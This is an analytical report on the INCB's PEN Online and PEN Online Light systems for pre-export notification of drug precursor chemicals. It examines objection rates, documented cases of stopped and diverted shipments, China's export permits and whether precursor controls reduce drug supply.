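Governments can't object through PEN Online to notices they haven't opened. If they viewed 85 per cent of the notices in 2024, they objected to about 9.4 per cent of those they viewed. A country can therefore have a low objection rate because the shipments are legitimate or because its officials don't open the notices.

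INCB does not explain why the rate went up. The 18 chemicals that came under control in December 2024 cannot be the reason, because the reporting year had ended a month earlier. Importing authorities may have become more careful, or exporters may have made more mistakes in their paperwork. A single large importing country may also have begun to reject every notice without a matching permit number, which alone could produce a thousand extra objections. A breakdown by country would help to choose between these explanations, and INCB presumably has the data to produce one.

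Most of the objections were administrative, so it is unsurprising that the authorities later released most of the shipments where they could not obtain evidence of illegal activity. Administrative objections still have some value, because a wrong quantity or an expired permit gives an official a reason to telephone the buyer, and the call may reveal that the buyer does not exist. INCB urges governments to investigate suspicious shipments and find out whether the order was an attempt at diversion. But a release is weak evidence that an order was innocent. Authorities may find no evidence because there was none or because they did not look very hard, and the published figures do not distinguish between the two.

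The objection rate is also far too coarse to show whether the system catches traffickers. Suppose that 30 of the 34,400 notices in 2024 were attempts to obtain chemicals for illegal laboratories. If importing governments had objected to all 30 rather than none, the rate would have been less than a tenth of a percentage point higher, and still about 8 per cent. A change in how one busy authority handles permits would affect the rate much more.

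The objection rate also doesn't measure deterrence. Traffickers who know that a regulator will see their order may buy from a domestic supplier instead, steal the chemical or switch to one outside the tables. None of these choices leads to an objection. If PEN Online deterred every trafficker, all the remaining objections would be about paperwork, but that would also be true if traffickers used fake companies with flawless papers that no authority ever questioned. Telling these two situations apart requires evidence from seizures, individual cases and the drug market.

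### Stopped shipments that governments do not report

The number of shipments that governments permanently stopped, together with their reasons, would be a better measure than the number of objections. INCB asks for this information on Form D, the annual questionnaire. Only nine governments provided it for 2023, and they seem to have stopped most of the shipments they reported because of administrative problems.

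The nine reports and the 2,750 objections do not cover quite the same period. The questionnaire covers the calendar year 2023, most of which falls in the earlier reporting year, when there were about 1,700 objections. Nine is also the number of governments that reported, and one government could report dozens of shipments. Even so, nine is very few compared with the 115 governments that had returned the questionnaire by November 2024, or with the many importing countries that must have raised the objections.

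Part of the difference is expected, because if the authorities corrected the papers and released the goods, they had no stopped shipment to report. But INCB says only that "the majority" of the shipments without evidence of crime went ahead, which could mean anything from a handful to more than a thousand permanently withheld orders in a year.

INCB also knows of shipments that governments stopped because of evidence of possible diversion but did not report on the questionnaire. These are the most informative cases, since regulators elsewhere could learn from them which companies and methods to look out for. Governments may leave them out, for example, because an investigation is continuing, or because the regulator who objects on PEN Online is in a different ministry from the person who fills in the questionnaire months later.

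The treaty probably does little to encourage governments to report stopped shipments. INCB's summary of what governments must report each year under article 12 lists seizures, the use of chemicals outside the tables, and methods of diversion and illegal manufacture, but not stopped shipments. When INCB calls on governments to share information about stopped shipments, it relies on paragraph 9, the duty to warn other governments of suspicious shipments. A government that has already telephoned the exporting country may feel it has done what the treaty requires.

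Reporting is patchy even where it is compulsory. Only 81 governments returned the questionnaire for 2023 by the deadline of 30 June 2024. By November, 115 had returned it, of which 63 reported seizures of chemicals in the tables and 33 gave information about methods of diversion and manufacture. A blank can mean that a government had nothing to report, so the missing answers are not necessarily failures to report.

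Thirty-eight African countries had sent nothing for 2023, and in Oceania only Australia and New Zealand had replied. Peru, Iran, Viet Nam and Nigeria were also missing, so the gaps are not limited to small states with little trade. Nigeria belongs to the task force that steers INCB's precursor operations.

According to the 2024 report, 26 governments had not returned the questionnaire for at least ten years, and another 14 had not done so for five. CND Blog records that the American delegation gave figures of 27 and 11 at the Commission's meeting in March 2026. By these figures, the total fell from 40 to 38, but the ten-year group grew by one.

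INCB could improve the record without waiting for these governments. A few weeks after an importing authority objects on PEN Online, the system could prompt both sides to record the outcome as release, correction, withdrawal by the company or permanent refusal, and to say separately whether they suspected diversion. INCB could then publish yearly totals without naming any company. This would add a small task to about 2,750 notices a year, and the answers would be much easier to interpret than the present objection rate.

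## Case records of shipments stopped and shipments diverted

Without totals of this kind, the best evidence on whether notices stop traffickers comes from individual cases. One well-documented case is enough to prove that the procedure can catch a bad order, or let one through, but not to establish how often either happens.

### Three tons of a fentanyl precursor

In March 2025, authorities used PEN Online to stop three tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone, a fentanyl precursor, in INCB's most publicised success. The chemical had entered Table I only on 3 December 2024. Before then, the treaty did not require an exporting government to tell anyone about such a shipment, so the case supports listing the chemical as much as it supports the web system. The quantity was unusually large, about five times the weight of all the ANPP, another fentanyl precursor, that governments seized in 2023.

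According to the UN Information Service, the shipment could have produced an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl. The range is wide, presumably because illegal laboratories get different yields from the same ingredients. Mishra converts these weights into 700 million to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses. The article's headline gives only the larger number and omits "potentially".

Dividing the weights by the doses gives about two milligrams a dose, which US drug authorities often describe as potentially lethal. The danger depends on the person, since regular opioid users can survive much more. At three milligrams a dose, the same fentanyl would make about 470 million to 1.1 billion doses. Both calculations assume that the buyer would have turned all three tons into fentanyl and that police would have seized none of it. Even an accurate dose count would not measure lives saved, because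 the buyer may have found another three tons elsewhere.

The press release, Mishra's article and INCB's 2025 presentation do not name the countries or companies involved. They also omit what raised suspicion, who objected and what happened to the chemical afterwards. These details affect how much credit PEN Online deserves. It would deserve most of it if an importing regulator read the notice and found that the buyer did not exist, but much less if the exporter had already reported a strange order to its own government.

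Readers also have to take INCB's word that the order was heading for an illegal laboratory, because 1-boc-4-piperidone, unlike some newly listed chemicals, has known lawful uses. Still, a three-ton order is suspicious, and INCB is probably right.

The timing may have helped. Traffickers have good reason not to place an order openly if they expect a regulator to see it, but three months after the listing some buyers and sellers may not have adjusted to the new rule. If so, regulators would catch more bad orders through notices soon after a chemical is listed than in later years, and this case would be a poor guide to how many to expect each year.

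### The French shipment to Libya

The best-documented case is a failure. In early January 2024, French authorities used PEN Online to notify Libya of a planned shipment of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as raw material. INCB made inquiries with the governments concerned because the quantities were large, the two companies appeared inexperienced, and it knew of earlier suspicious shipments of pseudoephedrine to Libya from other countries.

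The Libyan authorities found that the import permit was forged and objected in PEN Online before France's deadline. But French officials had already received an email, supposedly from someone at Libya's health ministry, saying that the order was legitimate. The French had released the goods by the time the objection arrived.

The chemicals never reached Libya, and there is no record of them leaving the EU. After online meetings with the countries involved, INCB came to believe that the chemicals were diverted inside the EU. Investigators were still trying to find the shipment when INCB completed its report for 2024.

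Most of the procedure worked. France sent the notice, INCB spotted the warning signs, and Libya checked the permit and objected in time. But French officials accepted a favourable answer by email and did not wait for one through PEN Online. Replies on PEN Online have to come from an authority's own account, which makes them harder to fake than an email in a health ministry's name.

If an exporting authority stops waiting once it has a favourable reply, a forged reply can shorten the wait. A simple remedy would be to let only replies in PEN Online end the waiting period early. Some lawful exporters would then wait the full three weeks because a foreign official had answered by email, but that seems a small burden for chemicals this sensitive. The remedy would not help if the importing authority answered late, or if a trafficker bribed an official who had an account.

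French officials could also have become suspicious earlier, since they presumably looked into the company when it applied for its licence. France's drug monitoring centre, OFDT (2026), reports that 500 to 600 companies make up the country's precursor market, all under one regulator in the economy ministry. That is few enough for a newcomer with a ton of methamphetamine precursors to stand out.

Another warning sign was that Libya had no lawful need for either chemical as raw material. If INCB's list of annual legitimate requirements had shown zero for Libya, French officials would have had strong grounds to hold the shipment even without a reply. INCB does not say whether the list gave a figure for Libya. Governments usually submit their estimates on INCB's annual questionnaire, and Libya had not returned one for at least ten years.

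The Libyan authorities checked the permit and answered in time, despite Libya's poor record of returning questionnaires. A government's failure to return questionnaires is therefore a poor guide to whether it reads its notices, and the many other countries with equally bad reporting records may read theirs too.

Libya could not refuse goods that never arrived, so the remaining safeguard was in Europe, where customs officers could have checked whether the shipment reached its exit point by the expected date. An early alarm might not have led to the recovery of the chemicals, but it would have given investigators more recent leads.

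Libya's objection is included in that year's 8 per cent objection rate, just like objections that stopped goods from leaving the warehouse, even though a ton of precursors went missing. The rate is therefore not a reliable measure of how much diversion was prevented.

### Orders from India to Yemen and Kenya

India is a major exporter of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, and its government told INCB of eight stopped shipments of the raw chemicals in 2023, totaling more than two tons. Two of these shipments, which together held nearly a ton of pseudoephedrine, were for Yemen. The objection to both was that the wrong office had issued the import permits.

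In May 2024, India used PEN Online to notify Kenya of another 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine. Kenya objected because the importer had no permit. The Indian authorities were investigating when INCB wrote its report. The report does not give the outcome, but nothing in it suggests that the goods left India.

The orders for Libya, Yemen and Kenya all had the same basic defect, which the importing government was best placed to discover. An Indian official may be unable to tell which office in Yemen can issue a permit, or whether a Kenyan company has one, but a regulator in the importing country can check a file. Advance notice is best at catching this kind of fraud, provided that the exporting authority still has the goods when the answer comes, as India apparently did and France did not.

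The Indian cases are less certain to have involved traffickers. Yemen has had rival administrations since its civil war began, so a permit from the wrong office could be a forgery, or it could be a real document from officials whom the competent authority does not recognise. In that case, the pseudoephedrine might have been for a genuine medicine factory. The Kenyan importer may have been a front, or it may have placed an order before applying for its permit. Stopping these shipments was reasonable either way, because the regulators could not verify them, but counting all 1.5 tons as prevented diversion would be too generous.

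INCB gives no reasons for the other six shipments that India stopped, and some of them probably had only administrative problems.

### Romania's rising requirement for ephedrine

Checking permits does not help when an importer has a genuine permit and the government has accepted the importer's need for the chemical. This seems to have happened in Romania, whose estimate of its annual legitimate requirement for raw ephedrine rose from one ton in 2021 to more than eight tons in 2022. In 2023, authorities in Czechia, Poland, Romania and Slovakia broke up a criminal network that had made and distributed at least 4.7 tons of methamphetamine. Romania reduced its estimate to zero.

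A Romanian company had supplied the network with medicines containing ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, in a form that made the chemicals easy to recover. INCB thinks this company's orders may explain the jump in the national estimate, with at least some of its medicines meant for illegal use from the start. The link is likely but unproven, since another company's plans could have contributed to the increase. However, the fall from eight tons to nothing suggests there were few other lawful buyers.

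Suppose the company had ordered three tons of ephedrine from outside the EU. That would have been three times the country's estimated annual need for 2021, and a careful exporting authority would have asked questions. But the same order would have been less than half of the estimate for 2022, which shows that a trafficker who can influence the estimate does not need to hide the order.

The best clue was the increase. Eight tons is about a thirteenth of the ephedrine in all the notices sent worldwide in the year to November 2024, which is a lot for a country of 19 million people. A regulator who saw an eightfold rise could have asked which company was behind it, which medicine the company made and who was buying so much of it. After the case, INCB similarly advised governments to watch for increases in the quantities that companies request and to examine the imports that follow.

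Even a perfect notice would have covered only part of the supply chain. The raw ephedrine might have appeared in PEN Online when it entered Romania, but the tablets would not have when they left for another member state, because of the gaps for medicines and for trade within the EU.

Romania reported seizing about 4.3 tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2023, nearly 1.4 tons of it in medicines. This was far more than the country had ever seized before. INCB suspects that the seizures came from the same case, though Romania gave no details.

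Demand continued after the network was broken up, and INCB says the authorities believe that criminals turned to smuggling pseudoephedrine medicines from several countries in Africa, Asia and Europe. In 2023 and 2024, police in Germany and the Republic of Moldova made eight seizures of such medicines that they suspected came from Egypt. Some of the tablets were in coffee bags. No one files a notice for smuggled tablets, so this trade would not appear in PEN Online even if every government used the system perfectly.

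### Operations Purple, Topaz and Pseudonym

The earliest of these three operations, Operation Purple, began in 1999 and focused on potassium permanganate, which waterworks use to treat drinking water and traffickers use to make cocaine. From 2001, Operation Topaz took a similar approach to acetic anhydride, the heroin precursor. The participating governments told one another about shipments in advance, checked the buyers and tried to trace seized chemicals back to the companies that had first sold them. Each operation focused on one chemical, which kept the work manageable before PEN Online existed.

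Both operations led officials to stop suspicious shipments. Such stops are weak evidence about the drug trade as a whole, because traffickers could look for other suppliers. In its report for 2024, INCB finds that most of the potassium permanganate that police seize now comes from the country where they seize it, and that traffickers make some of it themselves. Closer checks may have driven traffickers out of international trade, but traffickers may also have preferred local suppliers because the journeys were shorter and crossed fewer borders.

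INCB now has two standing programmes for this work. Project Cohesion covers the chemicals used to make cocaine and heroin, and Project Prism covers those used to make synthetic drugs. Their contact points in each country receive alerts about suspicious shipments and thefts, and occasionally take part in short operations.

In Operation Pseudonym, 60 countries and territories examined trade in ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in late 2024. INCB launched the operation in response to recent diversion and trafficking in Africa, Asia and Europe. Participants were to verify that apparently lawful shipments were lawful. When they found a suspicious shipment or made a seizure, they were to trace the chemicals back to where they had left lawful trade. Four international or regional bodies helped, including the World Customs Organization and the EU's anti-fraud office.

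India, Kenya, Romania and Yemen all joined the operation. France and Libya are not on INCB's list of participants, although the missing French shipment was among the most serious recent cases. The list also leaves out Egypt, Switzerland and Pakistan, which had the largest planned imports of pseudoephedrine that year after the United States. A shipment between two countries outside the operation would have received only the usual checks.

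The operation was still large enough to be informative. Exporting governments sent 5,506 notices for the two chemicals in the year to November 2024, an average of nearly 1,400 every three months. Officials could plausibly look into most of the orders that involved a participating country, including those that seemed normal. Individual case reports rarely cover normal-looking orders, since they start from an order that somebody already finds suspicious.

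INCB planned to give the outcomes in its precursors report for 2025. It presented that report to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs in March 2026, according to CND Blog's *plenary wednesday morning session 2* (2026). The most useful outcome of such an operation is the share of checked shipments that had a false buyer, a false permit or a missing delivery. A list of large seizures would be less useful, because it partly depends on how hard the police were looking that autumn.

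### Which cases become public

INCB decides which cases to publish, and it has an interest in showing that its system works. Its 2025 presentation lists the three tons of fentanyl precursor under "success stories". But INCB has released far more detail about the French failure, in its precursors report, than about that success, so it does not simply hide bad news. It may have found the French case more useful as a warning to other governments.

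INCB can publish only the cases it knows about, and governments do not report every shipment they stop. India is prominent in the published cases partly because it exports a lot of pseudoephedrine and partly because it reported the shipments it stopped. A country that had the same problems but reported nothing would appear to have fewer of them.

The case records don't include diversions that nobody noticed. The French shipment was nearly one of them. If INCB had not made inquiries and the Libyan authorities had not opened the notice, it would have been one more notice without a reply. The ton of chemicals would have counted as lawful trade with Libya, and PEN Online would have looked slightly better.

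An investigation in India gives an idea of how much can go unnoticed. It started with 50 kilograms of pseudoephedrine that traffickers meant to send to Australia and New Zealand. After three arrests, investigators had uncovered 45 shipments from the previous three years, totaling about 3,500 kilograms, considerably more than the total in the eight shipments that India stopped in 2023. INCB does not say whether anyone sent notices for the 45 shipments, but traffickers who smuggle a chemical normally have no reason to declare it.

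Other cases became public through criminal investigations and had little to do with advance notice. IRS's *Executive of Indian chemical company pleads guilty* describes how an Indian company, Raxuter Chemicals, sent about 20 kilograms of 1-boc-4-piperidone to New York in November 2024 in a package labelled as an antacid. The chemical's treaty listing took effect ten days later, but it would not have helped with a false label, because any advance notice would also have described the shipment as an antacid.

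In a separate case, DEA's *India-Based Chemical Company and Top Employees Indicted for Unlawful Import* reports charges that the defendants sold 25-kilogram quantities of the same chemical to an undercover agent in March and August 2024. They then allegedly negotiated a sale of four tons, half for Sinaloa in Mexico and half for the United States, which was larger than the order PEN Online helped stop the following March. Because the customer was an undercover agent, the alleged deal is evidence of what the sellers were willing to supply, not of a completed diversion.

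False papers can also conceal chemicals that never left the factory. In 2023, Indian authorities investigated a consignment of 3.96 million capsules for South Sudan, each of which should have contained 120 milligrams of pseudoephedrine. The samples they tested contained none. They arrested a director of the manufacturer on charges of diverting 475 kilograms of the chemical, the amount the capsules should have contained. South Sudan could have received a notice, confirmed that the buyer was real and accepted the medicine without learning that the pseudoephedrine was missing.

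Some precursors never enter lawful trade. Governments seized 15 tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2023, including about five tons in Pakistan's regions bordering Afghanistan and another two at the Dutch port of Rotterdam. INCB traces both to Afghanistan, and tests showed that the ephedrine in the Rotterdam consignment came from a plant. PEN Online did not fail in these cases, because there was no lawful sale to notify. But they mean that the published cases of false permits and false buyers are a poor guide to where methamphetamine makers get most of their supplies.

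The selection can also make the system look worse than it is, because traffickers whom it deters leave no case behind.

For orders that do go through PEN Online, the case records lack the number of attempts. Suppose traffickers place 20 such orders in a year, regulators catch four and INCB publishes two. The same two cases would appear if traffickers had placed only four orders and regulators had caught them all, so readers can't tell from the published cases whether the system missed 16 orders or none.

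INCB could learn more by asking governments to check a random sample of notices that drew no objection. Officials would visit the buyer some months later to check that the chemicals had arrived and gone into a lawful product. If they checked 300 of the 5,506 notices for ephedrine and pseudoephedrine and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of diversion was below 1 per cent. About 50 shipments a year could still be diverted at that rate, so a convincing test for these two chemicals would need a larger sample. The inspectors would also need to be able to detect diversion even when the papers that cleared the shipment appear to be in order.

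## Voluntary notices and export permits for chemicals outside the treaty

Officials could visit every buyer named in PEN Online and still miss traffickers who use chemicals that don't require a notice. Chemicals outside Table I and Table II have become "a major source of supply for illicit drug manufacture", according to INCB's *Precursors, chemicals and equipment* (2025).

Much of the evidence comes from the Precursors Incident Communication System (PICS), which INCB runs for sharing reports of seizures and other incidents. Of the 147 substances reported in one year, only 18 were under treaty control. INCB opened PICS in 2012, and by November 2024 it had more than 700 active users in 130 countries and territories.

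Of the other substances, 38 were on a watch list that INCB keeps for unlisted chemicals, 76 were on neither list, and 14 were cutting agents and similar additives. (With the treaty substances, these add up to 146, so one substance is missing from the breakdown.) Leaving out the additives raises the treaty's share only from 12 to 14 per cent.

PICS is better at showing which chemicals traffickers use than how much of each they use, because the counts depend on who reports. Incidents involving equipment rose from 14 to 130 in a year, but 109 of the 130 were pill presses and similar machines that one agency, US Customs and Border Protection, reported.

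Seizures also suggest that unlisted chemicals matter. In 2023 governments seized almost 56 tons of a family of amphetamine and methamphetamine precursors, enough to make about 15 tons of the drugs by INCB's estimate. The family was not added to Table I until December 2024, so in 2023 importing governments had no treaty right to advance notice of shipments of these chemicals.

### Designer precursors and medicines

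That family consists of designer precursors, which are made specifically to get around the controls. They serve the same purpose in an illegal laboratory as the controlled chemicals they resemble, but the law does not name them. Traffickers also use unlisted chemicals that have ordinary industrial uses, such as caustic soda, which factories buy in enormous quantities.

Since 2014, governments have added 28 of the 51 chemicals now in the treaty's tables, according to a timeline in INCB's 2025 presentation. INCB considers 22 of the 28 to be designer precursors with no known lawful use. The treaty's listing procedure takes months, which gives suppliers time to prepare a replacement. In 2026 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs adopted a resolution on faster early warning that covers designer precursors, as UNODC reports, but a warning does not create a duty to notify anyone.

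Exporting governments do not systematically send notices for medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine either, in this case because the treaty exempts finished products. The EU sends notices for them anyway, so whether an importing government is told about a shipment can depend on where it comes from. PEN Online Light may not fill this gap, because it focuses on chemicals outside the treaty's tables, and ephedrine and pseudoephedrine are in Table I.

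### How PEN Online Light works

Since October 2022, governments have been able to send notices about unlisted chemicals through PEN Online Light. It differs from PEN Online mainly in what the law requires and who may take part.

| | PEN Online | PEN Online Light |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Tables I and II | Chemicals outside the tables that can be used to make drugs |
| Treaty duty to notify | For Table I, if the importing government has asked | None |
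| Who may use it | Competent national authorities | Also other agencies that regulate unlisted chemicals or enforce the law on them |
| Exporting governments | 65 in the year to November 2024 | 15 from the launch to November 2024 |
| Notices | About 34,400 in that year | Almost 1,700 since the launch |

Opening the system to more agencies makes sense, because the office responsible for treaty precursors may have no authority over ordinary industrial chemicals. Regulators can also learn from the notices about companies they may have no record of, since a firm that trades only in unlisted chemicals may not hold a precursor licence.

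The system is voluntary for governments, but national law may require a company to declare its shipment. An exporting government can send a notice only if it knows about the shipment, and it usually knows because of such a law. About 50 countries control at least one unlisted chemical under national law. At least 35 of them had sent no notices through PEN Online Light by November 2024, although they presumably had some of the information they needed.

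One likely reason is that the exporting government does the work while the importing government gets most of the benefit. The treaty's confidentiality rule also appears to cover only notices under article 12, so companies may be more reluctant to have their customers' names sent abroad.

The 1,700 notices went to 66 countries and territories, about 85 per cent of them to Asia and the Americas. INCB also says 42 governments were using the system as exporters or importers. If both counts are right, at least 24 of the notified governments were not using it, so some notices probably went unread.

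### Objections to common industrial chemicals

Importing governments objected to about 13 per cent of the notices (roughly 220), compared with 8 per cent in PEN Online's latest reporting year. Most objections concerned caustic soda, acetic acid and GBL, an industrial solvent with a history of misuse. Exporters also sent more notices for these three than for any other chemicals.

INCB takes the objections as a sign that governments are concerned about certain unlisted chemicals entering their territory. Some governments probably are, but they would also object if an importer lacked the right national permit, and most objections in PEN Online are administrative. INCB does not say how many of the 220 shipments never left the exporting country or how many involved a suspected trafficker. Since the treaty doesn't control these chemicals, the exporting government also needs authority under its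 own law to hold the goods.

By July 2025, PEN Online Light had handled 2,400 notices since its launch and had active users from 80 countries and territories, according to INCB. PEN Online still handles more notices than that in a month. The rate on PEN Online Light had risen from about 70 notices a month to about 80. The count of 80 countries and territories may not be comparable with the earlier count of 42 governments. INCB did not give a new objection rate.

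In 2024 PEN Online Light tracked just over 700 shipments, totaling more than 136,000 tons and 3 million litres. The average was nearly 200 tons per shipment. PEN Online recorded 32,000 tons that year from 40 times as many shipments, although it also recorded 5 billion litres. Much of what PEN Online Light tracks must therefore be bulk industrial cargo.

In PICS, by contrast, more than 230 of the year's 500-odd incidents were at airports or at mail and parcel facilities. Someone who mails a designer precursor under a false description will not ask a regulator to send a notice, and honest notices would be rare because these chemicals have hardly any legitimate trade. PEN Online Light seems better suited to catching fraudulent buyers of ordinary chemicals.

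### China's non-objection letters

For certain chemicals and destinations, China does not allow an export until the importing government has provided a non-objection letter. This is stricter than PEN Online Light, under which an exporting government that gets no reply can still let the goods leave.

On 1 May 2024 China extended this requirement to 24 more chemicals, none of them in the treaty's tables. It also asked INCB to add them to PEN Online Light so that importing governments could receive notice of planned exports from China.

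The letters seem to be part of China's export permit system. A company probably obtains the letter first, then submits it with its permit application. WTO Center's *China tightens control over precursor chemical exports* reports that China added 24 chemicals on the same date to a permit list that then applied to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. The list for these three countries now has 41 chemicals, so if nothing else has changed, it had 17 before May 2024.

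Traffickers could forge a letter, as someone forged the import permit for Libya. Chinese officials could reduce this risk by asking the importing authority to confirm each letter through PEN Online Light, if that authority has an account.

### Permits for the United States, Mexico and Canada

On 10 November 2025 China began to require permits to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada. It has since added chemicals to the list twice. All three announcements came around the time of a meeting between Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

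| Chinese announcement | Chemicals on the list | Nearest meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | 13 | South Korea, October 2025 |
| 22 May 2026 | 16 | Beijing, about a week earlier |
| 22 September 2026 | 18 | White House, planned for the same week |

The September change also covers possible salts of the 18 chemicals, according to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026). Exports of the same 18 to most other countries do not need these permits, so a shipment sent to Mexico through a third country could leave China without one.

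China requires the permits under an existing regulation. Global Sanctions' *China adds US, Mexico & Canada adds precursor chemicals* (2025) explains that article 3 lets the government add countries to an annex, which previously named only Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. Exporters to North America may therefore also need a non-objection letter, but the announcements mention only the permit.

### The Chinese and American accounts

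The American account emphasizes US pressure on China. Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026) reports that the US government calls China the world's largest producer of many chemicals used to make fentanyl and other synthetic drugs, and has repeatedly urged Beijing to do more. The US also imposed a tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl. WorldECR's *China enacts restrictions on precursor chemicals to US following Trump-Xi deal* (2025) links the first permits to commitments in the October 2025 trade deal.

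Chinese officials present the permits as part of China's own long-running drug policy. In May 2026, the stated purpose was to strengthen export management and keep the chemicals out of drug production (Yang, 2026). China Daily's *Misuse of two chemicals in drugs flagged* (2026) cites official warnings dating back to 2019 and says China controlled 47 precursors by the end of 2025. Beijing published a report on its fentanyl controls in March 2025, and its foreign minister complained that the United States had answered Chinese goodwill with tariffs.

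The dates support the American account. New controls came within days or weeks of a meeting on three occasions, which is hard to explain without bargaining. Geopolitechs' *China export controlled more fentanyl precursor to enforce the Kuala Lumpur Deal* presents a translation of the November 2025 notice alongside another Chinese order from the same day, which suspended countermeasures against five US-related subsidiaries of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean. The shared date suggests that Beijing was carrying out a package of trade concessions.

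The tariff cannot be the whole explanation, because China added more chemicals in May and September 2026, after the US Supreme Court struck down the tariff in February. China may have wanted other concessions or a friendly summit, or its regulators may have decided that the new chemicals needed control. The regulation also predates the 2025 deal, as does China's largest known addition, the 24 chemicals it added in May 2024 for three other countries.

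The choice of destinations fits both accounts. By the time of INCB's 2024 report, only Canada, Mexico and the United States had reported notable seizures of fentanyl precursors, so a regulator with no interest in trade talks might have started with them too. Washington's bargaining probably explains when China imposed these permits and why they apply to North America, but not why China had a permit system at all.

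The announcements give the number of chemicals on the list, but not the number of permits China has granted or refused. Until China publishes those figures, the increase from 13 chemicals to 18 is evidence that the rules have widened, but not that fewer chemicals are reaching traffickers.

China also issues warnings about some chemicals. In May 2026 its narcotics commission named eight chemicals that could be used to make synthetic drugs, according to The Standard's *China adds chemicals to narcotics precursor list after Trump visit* (2026), and in September it warned exporters about two more. Under a 2019 notice, anyone who knowingly supplies an uncontrolled chemical for drug production can be liable as an accomplice. This rule covers even chemicals that no official has considered listing, but prosecutors have to prove what the seller knew.

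### Listing whole groups of chemicals

Governments can also write a list to cover a chemical and related chemicals, so that it applies to a new variant as soon as someone makes it, without a new proposal and vote. INCB calls this group scheduling, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs supported applying it to precursors in a March 2022 resolution.

The treaty additions of December 2024 covered 16 closely related designer precursors at once, but the Commission named each of them, so unnamed variants remain outside the treaty. China's domestic controls cover all esters (a type of chemical variant) of the substances concerned, including those the treaty does not name. Canada has extended its control of the fentanyl precursor 4-piperidone to the chemical's derivatives and analogues, which include 1-boc-4-piperidone, the chemical in the three-ton shipment of March 2025.

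The most striking evidence for group controls concerns finished drugs. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that US authorities seized from inbound shipments in 2016 and 2017 came from China. China responded to American concerns in 2019 by controlling all fentanyl-type substances as a class. The US State Department reported in 2025 that authorities had since detected almost no fentanyl arriving directly from China.

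The class-wide rule probably did much to end that direct trade. But it also led to a major change in trafficking patterns, and Washington now complains mostly about precursors. A group control can close one route while traffickers find another. Statistical studies can measure how often that happens better than a single case can.

Group controls place little burden on lawful businesses if every chemical in the group is a designer precursor with no lawful use. The burden is greater if the definition includes chemicals that drug companies and research laboratories need. A firm may have to apply for additional licences, delay orders while a regulator decides a borderline case, and pay a chemist to check its catalogue against the definition. Small suppliers might stop selling a useful chemical because the paperwork costs more than they earn from it.

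Companies may also struggle to find out which chemicals a definition covers. INCB has compiled a list of specific chemicals that fall within the broader definitions on its watch list, but it shares the list only with and through national authorities, presumably so that traffickers can't use it to choose chemicals. A legitimate company therefore has to ask its regulator for the list.

Customs officers have a related problem, because they rely heavily on product codes. INCB has asked the World Customs Organization for separate codes for the 18 chemicals listed in December 2024, but the official release is not due until 2028. An open-ended group would be even harder to code, since some of its chemicals do not exist yet.

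A sensible compromise is to use broad definitions for chemical families with almost no lawful trade and exempt small research quantities. The European Commission's proposed category for designer precursors would similarly set requirements by quantity and purpose. Group listing would not help with caustic soda or acetic acid, because the difficulty is telling a trafficker's order from thousands of ordinary ones. Advance notice makes more sense for chemicals like these, ideally only for unusual buyers or high-risk destinations.

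### Governments that chose to take part

PEN Online Light is good evidence that some governments will share details of their companies' exports even when no treaty requires it. The objections show that some importing officials read the notices and act on them. There is much less evidence that voluntary notice keeps chemicals from traffickers. INCB's 2025 presentation includes a "success story" for each system. The PEN Online story mentions the three tons of fentanyl precursor, while the PEN Online Light story gives only the number and size of the shipments tracked.

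The 15 exporting governments are also unlikely to be typical. They probably joined because they already controlled some unlisted chemicals, had staff to send the notices and expected little harm to their exporters. A government without these advantages might send incomplete notices or none at all, even if it agreed to join. The results so far are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the other exporting governments took part.

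Importing governments differ in the same way. Those most worried about unlisted chemicals have the strongest reason to open an account and read their notices, which would push up the objection rate. If less worried governments joined, the rate could fall from 13 per cent without any government checking its notices less carefully. So the higher objection rate does not show that voluntary notices are better than compulsory ones at finding suspicious orders.

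Exporting governments also choose which chemicals to include. If they leave one out because its manufacturers object, the published figures will not show the gap, because nobody knows how many shipments of unlisted precursors cross borders each year. The 2,400 notices could be a large or tiny share of the risky trade.

Some of the notices may not be a free choice by the exporter's regulator. China's 24 chemicals entered PEN Online Light because Chinese law already required a letter from the importing government, and Chinese officials needed a way to contact that government. INCB does not say how many of the notices came from China. If many did, a compulsory national rule caused part of the system's growth, and a purely voluntary scheme would probably attract fewer notices.

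## Studies of whether controls on precursor trade reduce drug supply

No published study appears to have tested whether PEN Online, or advance notice of exports in general, achieves its aim of making illegal drugs scarcer. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, searched 13 databases for quantitative studies of precursor controls up to February 2024. They found 26 studies covering 37 regulations and police actions, none of which was PEN Online. Nearly all the studies evaluated each law as a whole, so readers can't tell how much licensing, record-keeping or advance notice contributed.

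### Why nobody has measured the effect of PEN Online

An evaluation needs a clear starting date or a good comparison group, and PEN Online has neither. Governments exchanged notices by fax before 2006, and they joined the web system over many years. Most of the countries still without access are probably small importers, so they are a poor comparison for the 170 that have it. Only national regulators can see the notices, so outside researchers cannot check which orders had false buyers.

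PEN Online also launched while other controls were changing. Between November 2005 and March 2007, Mexico cut its pseudoephedrine imports and closed a large illicit importer, while the United States limited sales of cold medicines and began controlling a chemical used to make cocaine. A change in the drug market in those months could be due to any of these measures. Studies that credit one of them may have measured some effect of PEN Online as well.

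Another problem is that if Kenya began to check every notice carefully, the benefit might appear in other countries' drug markets. A narrower study could use customs statistics to see whether a country's pseudoephedrine imports fall after its government first requests notices. This would provide some evidence about diversion, but not about how much methamphetamine reaches users.

INCB's general claims of success do not measure the effect of PEN Online. For example, Mishra reports INCB's view that diversion of lawfully produced narcotic drugs is "very low", in an article that also gives the totals for PEN Online. But this claim is about finished drugs such as morphine, which governments control under other treaties through estimates and statistical reports.

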